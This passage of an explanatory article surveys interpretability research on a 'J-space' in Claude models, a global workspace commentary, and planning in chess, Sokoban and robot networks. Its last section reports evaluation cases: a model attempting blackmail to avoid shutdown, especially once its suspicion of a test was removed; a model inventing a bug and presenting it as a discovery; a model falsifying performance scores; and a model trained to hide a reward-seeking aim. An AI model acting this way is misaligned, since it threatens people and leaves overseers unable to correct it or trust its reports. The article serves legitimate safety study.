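| The model can report it | Swap "soccer" for "rugby" after asking the model to think of a sport | The model says it thought of rugby |
| The model can control it | Ask the model to work out 3² − 2 while it copies a sentence about a painting | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space, but not in the text |
| The model reasons with it | Swap "spider" for "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
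| Many processes can use it | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | Each answer changes to match |
| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model handles a Spanish passage | The model names the language as French but continues the passage in Spanish |

Results varied more in larger trials. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tested whether one direction could serve several kinds of question, using four kinds for each of four categories, such as countries and animals. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space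 or represent them in directions that the lens doesn't find.

A control experiment gives the best evidence that the J-space is special. The researchers found a direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, by averaging activity over prompts that implied the concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which made up about 10 to 15% of its variation, and a remainder outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the model's answers to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, or 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. An ordinary probe may therefore find a direction that is mostly irrelevant to how the model reasons with a concept.

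Even the presence of a word in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it. "Spanish" appeared there about equally often whether the model was naming the language or just continuing the passage, but the swap affected only the naming. In the earlier work on line lengths, the model broke lines in the right places with no numbers in its J-space when it was just continuing a text. Numbers appeared when someone asked how long a line was. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap didn't move the line breaks.

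### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each token, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active word directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. The model still wrote fluently, and it judged sentiment and grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before.

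Other abilities declined sharply. Under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems declined much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then contained the intermediate results. The model's descriptions of experience also became flat and mechanical, whether it was describing itself or an imagined person waiting for bad news.

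The researchers call tasks that survive suppression automatic and tasks that suffer flexible, but they have no way to predict which group a new task will fall into. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, which would make the distinction true by definition. Some results also fit the distinction poorly. The researchers count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet suppression harmed performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In most of the tasks that survived, the model has to choose or extract an answer, while in most of those that suffered it has to produce one, so the difference may be partly due to the form of the answer.

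### Two neuroscientists respond

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited on its work, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They are not detached judges, since the result supports their theory and the Anthropic team ran several tests in response to their suggestions, but those tests could have failed.

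One test concerned ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing change that global workspace theory predicts when information enters the workspace. The Anthropic team fed the model a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activity followed the proportions fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity matched one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Another test measured capacity. About 25 word directions are active at once, far more than the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. But many of those words are related, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

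Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference between transformers and brains. Loops between brain areas can keep a thought going without new input, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Transformers can partly make up for this, they think, by carrying out successive steps in successive layers and by reading back what they have written. They also proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns to link two stimuli separated by a second or two. According to their theory, this learning requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team suggested a version for language models, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's prediction when other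 words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent.

These experiments show that a theory of cognition can suggest useful questions that a search for the best stimulus would not. But the method keeps part of the older approach, the search for directions that each have a short label.

### Plans in games and robots

Games are the easiest place to look for activity that concerns the future, because researchers know the rules and can check what happens next. But they still have to distinguish a plan from a representation of the present. Dehaene and Naccache cite a language model trained on written chess games that turned out to encode the board and the players' strength. Such a rich representation of the current position doesn't show that the model looks ahead.

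*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of planning. It studies the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the program's usual search procedure. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token. In certain positions, altering the activity at the square of a future move disrupted the network's choice of the current move unusually strongly. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. Where the network identified a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network forms this plan of several moves in one forward pass.

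Research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, comes closer to following an agent through time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that carries its activity over from one step to the next. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's planned route. The map improved when the agent had extra time to compute, and changing the network's activity along the directions the probes had learned made the agent follow a different route.

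The method depended on knowing what a plan in Sokoban looks like, and few tasks outside games have a similar list of squares and directions to probe.

For robots, the evidence mostly concerns control. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues studied two models that take in camera images and instructions and output movements. They found directions inside the models associated with words for speed and direction of movement. Strengthening these changed the robots' behaviour, both in simulation and on a physical arm. Because the intervention continues while the robot moves, its effects extend over many steps. But finding a direction that makes an arm move faster does little to explain how the model decides what to pick up or keeps track of an unfinished task.

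### Language models at work

There is less evidence on language-model agents, although people now use them more than any other kind. Much of the evidence about their internals comes from Anthropic's own safety evaluations, to which Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens.

In one evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant. It read that an executive was having an affair, and then that the same executive planned to shut it down that day. Its J-space contained "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" while it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared earlier, which suggests that the model may have recognised the scenario as a test.

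The researchers then removed 28 word directions related to tests and fiction, and had the model respond 180 times. The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13. The model still refused in the great majority of cases, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test. But blackmail increased when the researchers reduced that suspicion, which is strong evidence that the suspicion mattered.

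Other cases came from audits of newer models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes a session in which someone gave the model invented search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, which it then left out of its answer without comment. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model switched to this plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another session, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

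The meaning of these readings depends heavily on context. The researchers took "fake" as a sign that the model had recognised a test in the first case, recognised false information in the second and intended to deceive in the third. All three interpretations are plausible, but much of the meaning comes from a person who already knows what happened, as it does when someone labels a unit from the photographs that activate it most. The researchers checked their interpretation only in the blackmail case, by removing the words and observing what the model did.

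The lens did better than its closest rival, the logit lens, on a model that other researchers had trained to please the biased systems that graded it and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the model's J-space at the start of its answers, even to a question such as "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens found neither word, and the words never appeared in the J-space of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

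A training experiment extends the evidence from reading to behaviour. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale from 0 (admits the invention) to 1 (presents it as real), its progress reports averaged 0.25 before training and 0.07 after. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22 but did not change the original model's. In a second test, which gave the model a role with hidden instructions to deceive, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

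Most of this evidence still comes from readings at single moments. A transcript may contain dozens of actions, but researchers apply the lens to one token's activity at a time, and the honesty test uses one report at the end. The blackmail experiment goes further because the researchers suppressed the directions throughout each response, but it too covers a single episode written in advance.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without the relations between them, so for an agent, "delete", "file" and "forbidden" could mean that the model plans to break a rule or that it has just remembered one. Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line breaks do. The researchers don't yet know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

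Attention also makes an agent's goal harder to track. Because a transformer can attend to any earlier token, it need not keep a goal active from one step to the next. It could store the goal in its activations at the original instruction and retrieve it only when a decision depends on it. A researcher looking for a "goal" feature that stays active throughout a task might then find nothing at most steps, even though the goal still governed the agent's actions. Testing this would require changing the stored goal at one step and tracing the effect through many later actions and tool results. The Sokoban researchers could do something similar because a plan in their game has a known form, but none of the experiments on language-model agents described here does so for a whole task.
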